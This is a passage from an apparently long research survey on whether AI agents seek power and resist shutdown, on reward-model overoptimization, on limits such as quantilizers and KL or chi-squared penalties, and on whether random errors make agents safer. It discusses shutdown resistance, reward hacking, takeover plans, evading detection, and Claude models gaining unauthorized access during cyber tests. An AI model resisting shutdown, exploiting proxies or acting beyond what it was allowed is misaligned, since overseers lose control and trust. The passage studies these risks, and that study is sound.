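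Turner and Tadepalli call an agent's way of deciding retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of end states to another. Let A be the end states that involve shutdown and B those that involve staying on. Suppose that every goal that makes the agent favour A can be turned into n goals that make it favour B by swapping scores between end states, and that no goal turns up twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of a goal,

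number that favour B ≥ n × number that favour A

For the robot, n is 2, because the score for being off can be swapped with either the score for coffee or the score for the post. For the maximizer, four of the six goals favour staying on and two favour shutdown. For the satisficer, two goals favour staying on and the other four make staying on and shutdown equally likely.

The limit does change how strongly the robot resists shutdown. If disabling the off switch took 1 point off its score, the maximizer would still do it whenever coffee or the post scored 10. The satisficer would have no preference between shutdown and staying on as long as both cleared the threshold. It ends up staying on only because staying on leads to more of the acceptable end states. Designers could use this indifference by adding a rule that the robot accepts shutdown whenever being off is good enough, which it would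 be under four of the six goals. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the robot's choice would no longer depend on the scores alone. But being off will often score badly when a task is unfinished, so the rule would fail in many of the cases where people need it.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires an agent that chooses among final results and is competent enough to reach them. An agent that presses buttons at random usually dies early in Pac-Man, but one that picks a random end state and works towards it usually has to survive. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

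"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" illustrates the role of competence with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning method, couldn't find its way out of the first room, so offering it rewards for items in other rooms couldn't get it to go there. Go-Explore, a later method, explored much better, so rewards could direct it to many more goals. If this holds generally, a weak agent's failure to seek power is poor evidence that a stronger version will be safe.

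The result also depends on how the end states are arranged. Swapping scores must correspond to swapping real options, and staying on must lead to enough options to match those reached through shutdown several times over. Not every task meets these conditions. If the robot could make the coffee or fetch the post before accepting shutdown, it would no longer have to give up those results to shut down, and the count might not favour staying on.

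Finally, the theorem counts the possible rearrangements of a goal, not how often developers produce each one. Turner and Tadepalli list several cases where it gives no cause for concern, including an agent with the right goal and an agent that isn't retargetable. They also didn't see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states where the agent can observe only part of its situation, which arguably describes the real world.

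### Whether "most goals" describes trained agents

Most possible strings of characters aren't working programs, but programmers don't pick strings at random. Developers likewise train AI systems towards a narrow set of goals, so a fact about most possible goals may be weak evidence about the goals that training produces. As Turner has argued, reward changes a system's behaviour during training without necessarily giving it the goal of maximizing reward.

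The sceptics' best reply is that the theorem matters when developers don't know which goal a system has learned. If they could check, they wouldn't need to consider most goals. When they can't, the number of goals that favour power-seeking is a reason for caution, but it isn't the probability that the system will seek power.

Turner (2022) went further in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, inferring that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most goals conflict with human ones. He put the chance that misaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. That estimate can't be derived from the theorems, and by 2024 he was much less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems do not strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe.

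The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and considers maximizers with randomly generated goals. Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. If the first option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take a small risk to get it.

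Real options are rarely so easy to compare, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, each worth 1 if the agent likes it and 0 if it doesn't. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other nine. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one values these options at 1 and 0.92, so it chooses the first. An agent that likes only one outcome values them at 0.11 and 0.25, so it chooses the second. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

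Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception because no maximizer could do better than to have it. Tarsney therefore expects his results to predict more about an AI system with a good chance of near-total control than about one with many powerful rivals. He points out that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

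His agents are all maximizers, though. A satisficer that can already meet its target gains nothing from absolute power and has no reason to take risks for it. So the part of the argument in which agents make sacrifices for power doesn't apply to such a satisficer, although it may still end up with power if many of its acceptable plans involve gaining it.

### Human habits and fixed designs

Turner and Tadepalli's proof for quantilizers assumes a base distribution that treats all available results equally, unlike one based on human behaviour. If people in a given job ignore an instruction to stop one time in 1,000, a quantilizer based on their behaviour with q = 0.1 ignores it at most 1% of the time, however many end states it could reach by staying on. This seems the best reply for defenders of quantilizers. It also explains why imitation is hard to redirect, because an imitator's behaviour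 depends on what people do as well as on scores.

However, people also seek power in ordinary ways, such as looking for promotion, building up savings and trying not to lose their jobs. If 10% of managers would respond to a threatened budget cut by hiding money, and doing so scored highest on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do it every time. Turner has conjectured that the theorem extends to any base distribution that gives enough probability to the options that gaining power opens up.

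Preventing an agent from altering itself is another partial answer. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent could stay mild if all its thinking ran on fixed, known procedures and it built nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. These restrictions would almost completely answer the argument about self-replacement, but they wouldn't remove a preference for staying on, since a robot with fixed code has the same three end states to choose from. They would also rule out writing software, one of the most useful things AI agents do.

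### What to look for in real agents

Researchers could test Armstrong's argument by giving an agent a threshold and the ability to edit the settings that enforce it. The argument would gain support if the agent removed the limit mainly when it would otherwise fall short, as in the game show, and lose support if the agent left the settings alone in those cases without being told to. Letting the agent revise itself many times would show whether it gradually loses its limits and whether it ever restores them.

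A similar test could offer the agent two helpers that would both meet its target, a mild one and a maximizer. Choosing the maximizer about half the time would fit an agent that accepts its limit but doesn't insist on it. For an agent meant to be a quantilizer, researchers could also compare its choices with people's. If it picked the maximizer more than 1/q times as often as they did, it wouldn't be quantilizing correctly.

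To test the theorem on retargetable agents, researchers could change which results earn a reward and how many of them require the agent to stay on. As that number grows, an agent that chooses by scores alone should accept shutdown less often, on average over the goals. If it accepted shutdown equally often with two such results and with two hundred, something other than the scores would be affecting its choices.

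The 2025 shutdown experiments on language models don't settle this, because they interrupted unfinished tasks. It would be useful to compare agents interrupted in the middle of a task with agents interrupted just after finishing. Resistance only in the middle would be consistent with wanting to stay on for the sake of the task. If agents also resisted after finishing, with nothing left to gain, they would probably have learned to value staying on for its own sake, and limiting how hard they pursued the task would do little about that.

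## How much optimization a flawed objective can bear

Even if an agent always keeps its limit on optimization, designers must set that limit at the right level. An agent that optimizes too little does no better than the behaviour it started from, while one that optimizes too much exploits the flaws in its objective. Researchers disagree about whether some level in between is both safe and useful, and whether designers could find it before the agent does harm.

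### The rise and fall of true reward

The best-known measurements come from the OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to compare a proxy's scores with the true reward at many levels of optimization pressure. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true reward. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies, and then optimized a language model against each proxy.

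The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling it followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d)

where R is the gain over the original model, d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 4 nats (the best of about 150 answers), the whole gain has gone by 16 nats (the best of about 24 million). Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, R = d × (α − β × ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences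 without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimization leads to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. Random errors that follow a bell curve and are unrelated to an answer's quality can't explain the fall, because with only such errors, a wider search would still find better answers on average, despite the optimizer's curse. To illustrate their explanation, suppose the quality of ordinary answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy ranks them perfectly. But one answer in a thousand contains a trick that makes the proxy score it above all the ordinary ones, although the answer's quality is only average.

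| Answers drawn | Chance that a trick wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0 |

In OpenAI's experiments, larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons could withstand more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This suggests that an optimization limit might carry over to a more capable model, but the experiments compared only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues point out that neither model was capable enough to manipulate its proxy on purpose.

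They also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, so a limit that is safe for one may be much too high or too low for the other. Within reinforcement learning, penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence from the original model.

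### How the budget depends on data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(K, ln M)

where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons. The square root comes from the bell curve. If the quality of answers has a standard deviation of σ, the best of n answers is on average no more than σ × √(2 ln n) better than a typical one, and a budget of K nats allows about as much selection as choosing among eᴷ answers.

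The data impose a second ceiling. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of these will be relevant to any one prompt. Even a perfect analysis of the data could therefore do no more than find the best of about 2pM answers. Together, the two ceilings give

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should scale with ln(pM). Developers waste some of their data if the budget is smaller, and risk optimizing for the proxy's errors if it is larger.

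Suppose developers have 300,000 comparisons and 1% of the answers are relevant to a given prompt. The rule suggests a budget of about ln 3,000, or 8 nats, which is equivalent to picking the best of roughly 8,100 answers. This limits the gain to at most 4 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the budget to 10.3 nats and the limit to about 4.5 standard deviations, only 13% higher.

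To test the square-root law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. With the smallest proxies and error-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit stayed above 94% in all ten settings, including some where random noise had changed a third of the labels. (A curve based on plain ln M did about as well for the smallest proxies, but slightly worse for the larger ones.)

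This is good evidence about the height of the peak, but the experiments didn't test whether the budget rule predicts its location. The theory doesn't locate the peak precisely either. The gain it guarantees stops growing at a budget of ln(p√(2M)), which in the example is 2 nats, or the best of 20 answers. The developers would still have to look for the peak by experiment, somewhere between 20 and 8,100 answers. They would also have to estimate p, and an estimate ten times too high raises the budget by 2.3 nats, which allows about ten times as many draws.

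The theorem doesn't explain the fall in true reward either. It uses an ideal proxy, the best possible estimate from the data, and optimizing that proxy beyond the ceiling is useless but harmless. The harm comes from proxies whose estimates are wrong and overconfident.

### Errors with heavy tails

The harm from optimizing a flawed objective depends partly on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Stock returns have heavy tails, unlike normal distributions.

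If the errors have a heavy tail, a limit on KL divergence does not limit the average proxy score. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. An optimizer could raise the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which would add at least 10 points to the average score and use only 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 would also add at least 10 points, but use only 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1% would use about 5,000 nats.

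In the version that changes the model least, it behaves as it did before in 99.999% of cases, so its true value hardly changes, provided that true value is not itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean this combination of an enormous proxy score and no improvement over the original model. If the rare cases were market crashes, the result would also be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

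A similar result holds for an agent that picks at random among all the options that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to what it would be with no threshold. This applies to a satisficer with a very high threshold and to a quantilizer with a very small q.

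With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, more optimization pressure keeps helping. Without independence, this can fail. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy rates excellent and terrible answers exactly right but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality and are not heavy-tailed. But as the threshold rises, nearly all the answers above it are mediocre ones that the proxy overrated, and the average true value falls back to that of the original model.

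Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two open reward models mostly resembled a bell curve. When they searched for strings with unusually high scores, the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take 13 nats and add very little reward. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall anyway, so the errors probably depend on quality, as in the counterexample. Heavy tails may be more of a problem for other objectives, such as profit. Developers could cap a trading agent's reward to remove the tail, but a large loss and a ruinous one would then receive the same reward.

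In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on related theorems that compare the tails of the true value and the proxy's error. If the true value has the heavier tail, optimization stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit. They think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves out many aspects of what people want, and the error can grow along any of them. This conclusion seems too strong to draw from theorems about particular families of distributions, but observing ordinary behaviour can't rule out the harmful case, because extreme errors are rare there.

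### Why the type of limit matters

KL divergence is an average over everything an agent might do, so a small total can hide a huge increase in one rare action. Suppose an action has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution. Raising it to 10% and shrinking everything else in proportion gives a divergence of

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999) ≈ 0.6 nats

This divergence is smaller than that of a model that always gives one of two equally likely replies. A quantilizer with q = 0.55 also has a divergence of about 0.6 nats, but it multiplies any action's base probability by at most 1/q, so the same rare action has a probability below 1 in 5,000.

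Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a different measure, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x)

Because χ² divides by the old probability Q(x), it becomes very large when a rare action becomes common. Raising the probability of the 1-in-10,000 action to 10% gives a χ² of about 100, compared with 0.8 for the quantilizer. The table shows how far each limit would let that probability rise.

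| Limit | Highest probability of the rare action |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.6 nats | 10% |
| χ² divergence of 0.8 | 0.9% |
| Best of 4 answers (0.64 nats) | 0.04% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.55 (0.6 nats) | 0.018% |

A KL limit permits the 10% but doesn't make it happen. With a KL penalty, the best strategy multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of its score, so a rare action becomes common only if its score is far above the rest, as a market crash's is. The trading agent's human models crash the market once in 10,000 days, for a profit of $20,000 and damage of $1 million. Copying them is worth $1,602 a day after subtracting the damage. If a KL-limited agent moves just 0.009 nats away from them, a crash becomes six times as likely and the daily value falls to about $1,250. More optimization pressure lowers the value further. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 moves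 2.3 nats, over 250 times as far, but raises the value to $4,015, because its choices don't depend on how much more profitable the crash is than the next-best plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues also apply the limit to a different measure, comparing how often the agent and the base policy visit each state and take each action there. Developers of language models usually compare the probabilities of actions, but a small change in actions can lead to very different states. A delivery robot that takes one wrong turn at the start of a thousand-step trip has changed only one action, yet it may spend the rest of the trip in the wrong town.

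Their guarantee depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. If both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²)/r

The subtracted term is the most that the proxy could have gained from the part of it that has nothing to do with the true reward. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the matching penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).)

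Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. An agent that picks at random from the top half of the base distribution has a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, so its true gain is at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.25. If it picks from the top tenth, χ² is 9 and the proxy gain is 1.75, so the lower bound on its true gain is slightly below zero and it might do worse than the base policy. A correlation of 0.8 is high for a proxy, but it guarantees an improvement only under fairly mild selection.

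Limiting the states visited gave better true reward than no limit in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. A χ² penalty was often better than a KL penalty and less sensitive to the penalty's strength. Laidlaw and colleagues credit mainly theoretical work by Huang and colleagues in 2024 with proposing χ² for learning from preferences. Audrey Huang and colleagues studied best-of-n sampling in a 2025 paper, and Aouad and colleagues list their work among the methods that reduce over-optimization by treating uncertain scores pessimistically.

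r is hard to measure when the harm is rare. For the human traders, the correlation between profit and true value is about −0.03, because the rare crashes outweigh everything else, so profit is not a proxy for true value under Laidlaw's definition. But designers who check 1,000 of the traders' actions will probably see no crash. They would then measure a correlation of 1 and conclude from the formula that they needed no penalty. The quantilizer's designers have the same trouble estimating its hidden cost, but its cap on each action holds even if their estimate is wrong.

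### Stopping before the fall

Designers could also monitor training and stop it in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop that doesn't require seeing the true reward. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces.

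Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. The policy then slides along that face, which turns its path away from the proxy's direction, and each new face can turn it further. Suppose the designers know that the true reward points within 30 degrees of the proxy. Any move within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is then within 90 degrees of the true reward's, so it can't reduce the true reward. But if a face turns the path by 70 degrees, the angle to the true reward could be 100 degrees, and further training might reduce the true reward while the proxy score still rises. The rule is therefore to stop training when the path would turn more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction.

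Karwowski and colleagues tested agents in many small simulated worlds, using pairs of true and proxy rewards that differed by varying amounts. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. That is a large loss when about four in five experiments had no drop to prevent, though it may be worth accepting if a drop would be a disaster. The drops were less severe when agents were myopic, which is some support for short planning horizons.

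The guarantee depends on the designers' estimate of the angle. If they forget about market crashes, the true angle may be much larger than they think, and the rule will let training continue for too long. The rule also requires calculating the direction of each training step in the space of all states and actions, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a language model.

### Very capable agents with a fixed objective

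*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the amount of optimization a fixed objective can bear doesn't grow with the agent's abilities, so a sufficiently capable maximizer will exceed it. The argument applies to objectives that score only outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. An objective that scores the actions themselves, such as how closely they resemble a person's, falls outside it.

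They define catastrophe by comparison with two uninformed agents. One knows nothing about its environment or what people want. A robot like this falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other understands its environment perfectly but maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want, and it may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between these two. On this definition, the danger comes from competence, since an incompetent agent can't cause the rare and extreme outcomes that do the most damage.

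In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is safe with probability s, and the agent can reach it with probability a, all independently. The agent finds out which outcomes it can reach and picks the one that the proxy ranks highest. The designers don't know in advance which these will be, so the proxy has to put safe outcomes at the top of the ranking for every set that the agent might face. For the agent to end in a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

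(1/a) × [v × log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what people want. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designers want a safe result half the time, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If the agent can reach any given outcome with a probability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect real tasks to be far worse. They suggest that describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them.

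These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one outcome is good learns nothing about any other. Real reward models do generalize. In Aouad's experiment, proxies trained on at most 300,000 comparisons improved answers to prompts that were not in their training data. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. They argue that grouping won't help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be reachable or unreachable together.

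That reply is weak for some groups. The bound uses the value of *a* for the group easiest to reach. "Leave the power grid running as it does today" describes a huge number of outcomes, and the agent can nearly always bring one of them about. With *a* close to 1, the bound falls from 4 million bits to 4, and the theorem then gives no reason to think that safety requires an impossible amount of information. A safe objective may still be hard to write, since a low bound guarantees nothing and an agent that always leaves the grid alone isn't worth building. But the case for catastrophe has to rest on a different claim, that reward models stop generalizing when an agent reaches outcomes very unlike any that people have rated. OpenAI's curves give that claim some support.

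Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favour of limits, which they call Goldilocks' law. Here the agent chooses a distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

where P₀ is an even spread over the best uninformed policies and λ is the optimization pressure. However little information the designers can provide, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better on average than without any optimization. The only substantial condition is that some of the uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

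At very low pressure, the change in true value is λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true value under P₀. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first, even if maximizing it would cause a disaster. Unlike the catastrophe theorem, this result doesn't require rewards to be independent, so the argument that some limited pressure is better than none is stronger than the argument that unlimited pressure ends in catastrophe.

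However, this is only an existence proof. It doesn't identify the proxy or the amount of optimization pressure, and the improvement could be tiny. It also doesn't apply to every proxy designers might choose. For example, profit has a negative covariance with true value for the human traders, so a KL-limited trading agent does worse than they do at every λ above zero.

### Finding the right level for long tasks

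Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimization a flawed objective can bear, because that would require a mathematical description of what people really want. They conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimization, with a safety margin. But developers can't tell how large the margin should be without knowing that amount, so the argument supports caution rather than any particular limit.

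Developers may still be able to find the peak by experiment, as OpenAI did. They can't do it the same way for an agent that spends days on a real task, because they have no gold model for such work. They would need a separate measure of success that is never used in training, such as experts' detailed reviews or whether software still works after a year of use. They could then hold the proxy fixed, increase optimization in steps, and see when success on the separate measure starts to fall.

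The most informative version of this experiment would use increasingly capable agents. If the peak stayed in the same place, as it did for OpenAI's two model sizes, developers could set a limit using a weaker agent and apply it to a stronger one. If the peak came earlier each time, or the fall beyond it became steeper, that would favour Marklund's view, and a limit that was safe for one generation would be dangerous for the next. Under Aouad's rule, the best KL budget should rise by about 2.3 nats with ten times as many comparisons. Developers could record that prediction beforehand and test it in the same experiment.

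Average results aren't enough when the worry is a rare disaster. To be 95% confident that disasters happen in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without one. If each run lasts a day, that is more than eight years of agent time. Running many copies at once would be faster, but someone would still have to check each result for harm that the proxy missed. It would make sense to use the same runs to compare different kinds of limit, matched by true performance instead of KL divergence. A quantilizer's cap should then produce fewer disasters than a KL penalty if dangerous actions are rare in the base distribution, but should have little advantage if they are common.

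All of these tests hold the objective fixed, but developers can also correct it as they go. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers collected fresh ratings and retrained the proxy k times during reinforcement learning. If α and β stayed the same each time, the gain at distance d would rise by β × d × ln k, and the highest possible gain would be k times as large. They expect this result to break down beyond some number of rounds. Marklund and colleagues also see continual updating as a possible way to reduce risk without limiting an agent's abilities, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. For long tasks, that probably depends on whether people notice a flaw in the objective before the agent does something irreversible.

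## Whether mistakes and weakness make an agent safer

An agent that is bad at pursuing a flawed objective may do no harm, like the robot in Marklund's argument that falls over and lies there. Today's AI systems make plenty of mistakes, so it is tempting to count those mistakes as protection. How much they protect anyone depends on their cause. The trading agent whose most profitable plan would crash the market might fail to carry it out for any of these reasons:

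| Cause | What the agent does | Likely effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Starts the ten large sales but mistypes an order | Fewer slips, so the plan works more often |
| Systematic bias | Always overestimates the cost of large sales, so it rejects the plan | Unclear, since the bias could shrink, persist or reverse |
| Low capability | Never works out that the sales would pay off | It finds the plan |
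| Deliberate restraint | Can find the plan, but a rule such as quantilizing makes it very unlikely to choose it | Little, as long as the rule stays in force and its base distribution is sound |

### Artificial stupidity

Some researchers propose building human weaknesses into machines. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers deliberately limit it to match human ability. Video-game designers already do this, for example by making an enemy miss its first shot so that the player can tell where the attack is coming from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, no more capable than an average person. They fear that people could lose control of a far more capable system.

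They propose limits on both hardware and software. The system would have at most 10 GB of storage, less than the roughly 12 GB that English Wikipedia took up in compressed form, to keep it from storing all human knowledge. Its short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to stored information, and it would take longer to decide when there were more alternatives, as people do. It could not rewrite its own code or erase the logs of its actions.

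They also list human biases that might make the system safer. Four of them show how the idea is supposed to work and where it might go wrong:

| Bias | Intended protection | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy: underestimating how hard a plan is | The system can't successfully plan a takeover | It attempts plans that a realistic system would reject |
| Functional fixedness: seeing only the usual use of an object | It doesn't hack things or turn them into weapons | It can still do harm by ordinary means, such as selling shares |
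| Confirmation bias: favouring evidence for existing beliefs | It goes on believing that it should help people | It holds on to a mistaken belief just as firmly |
| Spotlight effect: overestimating how many people are watching | It behaves the same with and without supervision | It still does harm that observers wouldn't recognize |

The planning fallacy looks especially unreliable as a safeguard. Suppose an agent gains 100 points if a takeover attempt succeeds and loses 50 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 10%, the attempt has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35, so an agent with accurate beliefs doesn't try. An agent that puts its chances at 60% calculates an expected value of +40 and goes ahead. The attempt will probably fail, but it may still hurt people, and one in ten such attempts will succeed.

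Functional fixedness is more promising because it removes unusual options from consideration, much as a base distribution of human behaviour makes them rare. The protection comes from this specific restriction, so the agent could be excellent at everything else.

Small language models have weakened the case for the storage limit. Zephyr-7B, the model used in the SITAlign experiments, has about seven billion parameters, so it would fit into 7 GB at one byte per parameter. It can discuss much of what is in Wikipedia without storing the text. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) classes artificial stupidity as "substrate-dependent" because it relies on matching a machine's hardware to the human brain's. But a given amount of hardware can support very different levels of ability. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognized this problem with processing speed, noting that an AGI might use each operation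 far more efficiently than a brain does.

They also acknowledge that their proposal assumes both that developers will reach AGI by imitating the brain with neural networks and that such a heavily constrained system can still be generally intelligent. They add that preventing self-improvement may be very difficult and might even conflict with letting people correct the system, and that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design. At best, the design would keep one generation of systems weak. Its most useful part may be the logs, which would also help people supervise a strong agent.

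### What random slips prevent

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is enough to spoil a lot of long, useful work, but it doesn't correct an agent's wrong goal. If an agent with such a goal needs ten sales to crash the market, it will make all ten without a mistake 99% of the time.

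A higher slip rate would stop more harmful plans, but it would also ruin more honest work. Suppose a cheat takes 25 steps, the honest solution takes 10, and any slip ruins either. To make the cheat fail nine times in ten, designers would need a slip rate of nearly 9% per step, and the honest solution would then fail about 60% of the time. Retries would undo most of the protection, because 22 attempts with a 10% chance each have a 90% chance of at least one success.

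An agent's mistakes also affect the behaviour that people rely on for safety. If it randomly misreads instructions, it will sometimes misread an order to stop. A person's mistakes can have a similar effect, because in the off-switch game they weaken the agent's reason to defer to her.

An agent can be less safe when it misunderstands its situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude AI models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. If the models believed the instructions, they would have mistaken real attacks for harmless exercises.

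The strongest argument for random slips is that they help people catch a bad agent. If an agent slips on average once every 1,000 steps and every slip leaves a visible trace, a secret plan that takes 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of leaving at least one. But this only helps if someone is watching for traces and can stop the agent in time, and a short plan will usually leave none.

### Coherent and scattered failures

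Random error would matter more if it came to dominate the failures of advanced systems. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study led by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into squared bias and variance, as Gigerenzer and Brighton did for simple rules, but over repeated runs of the same model on the same task. They then define

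error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a coding agent passes an automated test of its code in half its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average is 0.5 and the target is 1, so the squared bias is 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so the error-incoherence, which is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency, is 50%. An agent that always fails has an error-incoherence of 0%, while one that fails one run in ten has 90%. A very reliable agent can therefore have a high score.

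The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were still substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate.

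Larger Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained models to imitate an optimizer moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

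Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems on complex tasks to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. This is somewhat reassuring about takeovers, which probably require sustained effort, but industrial accidents can also be disastrous.

The reassurance may not last, because developers have good commercial reasons to remove random error. When the team averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of up to 32 runs, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 23%, so most of the remaining error is consistent. An agent usually can't undo real-world actions and average over several attempts, but the researchers expect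 other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect.

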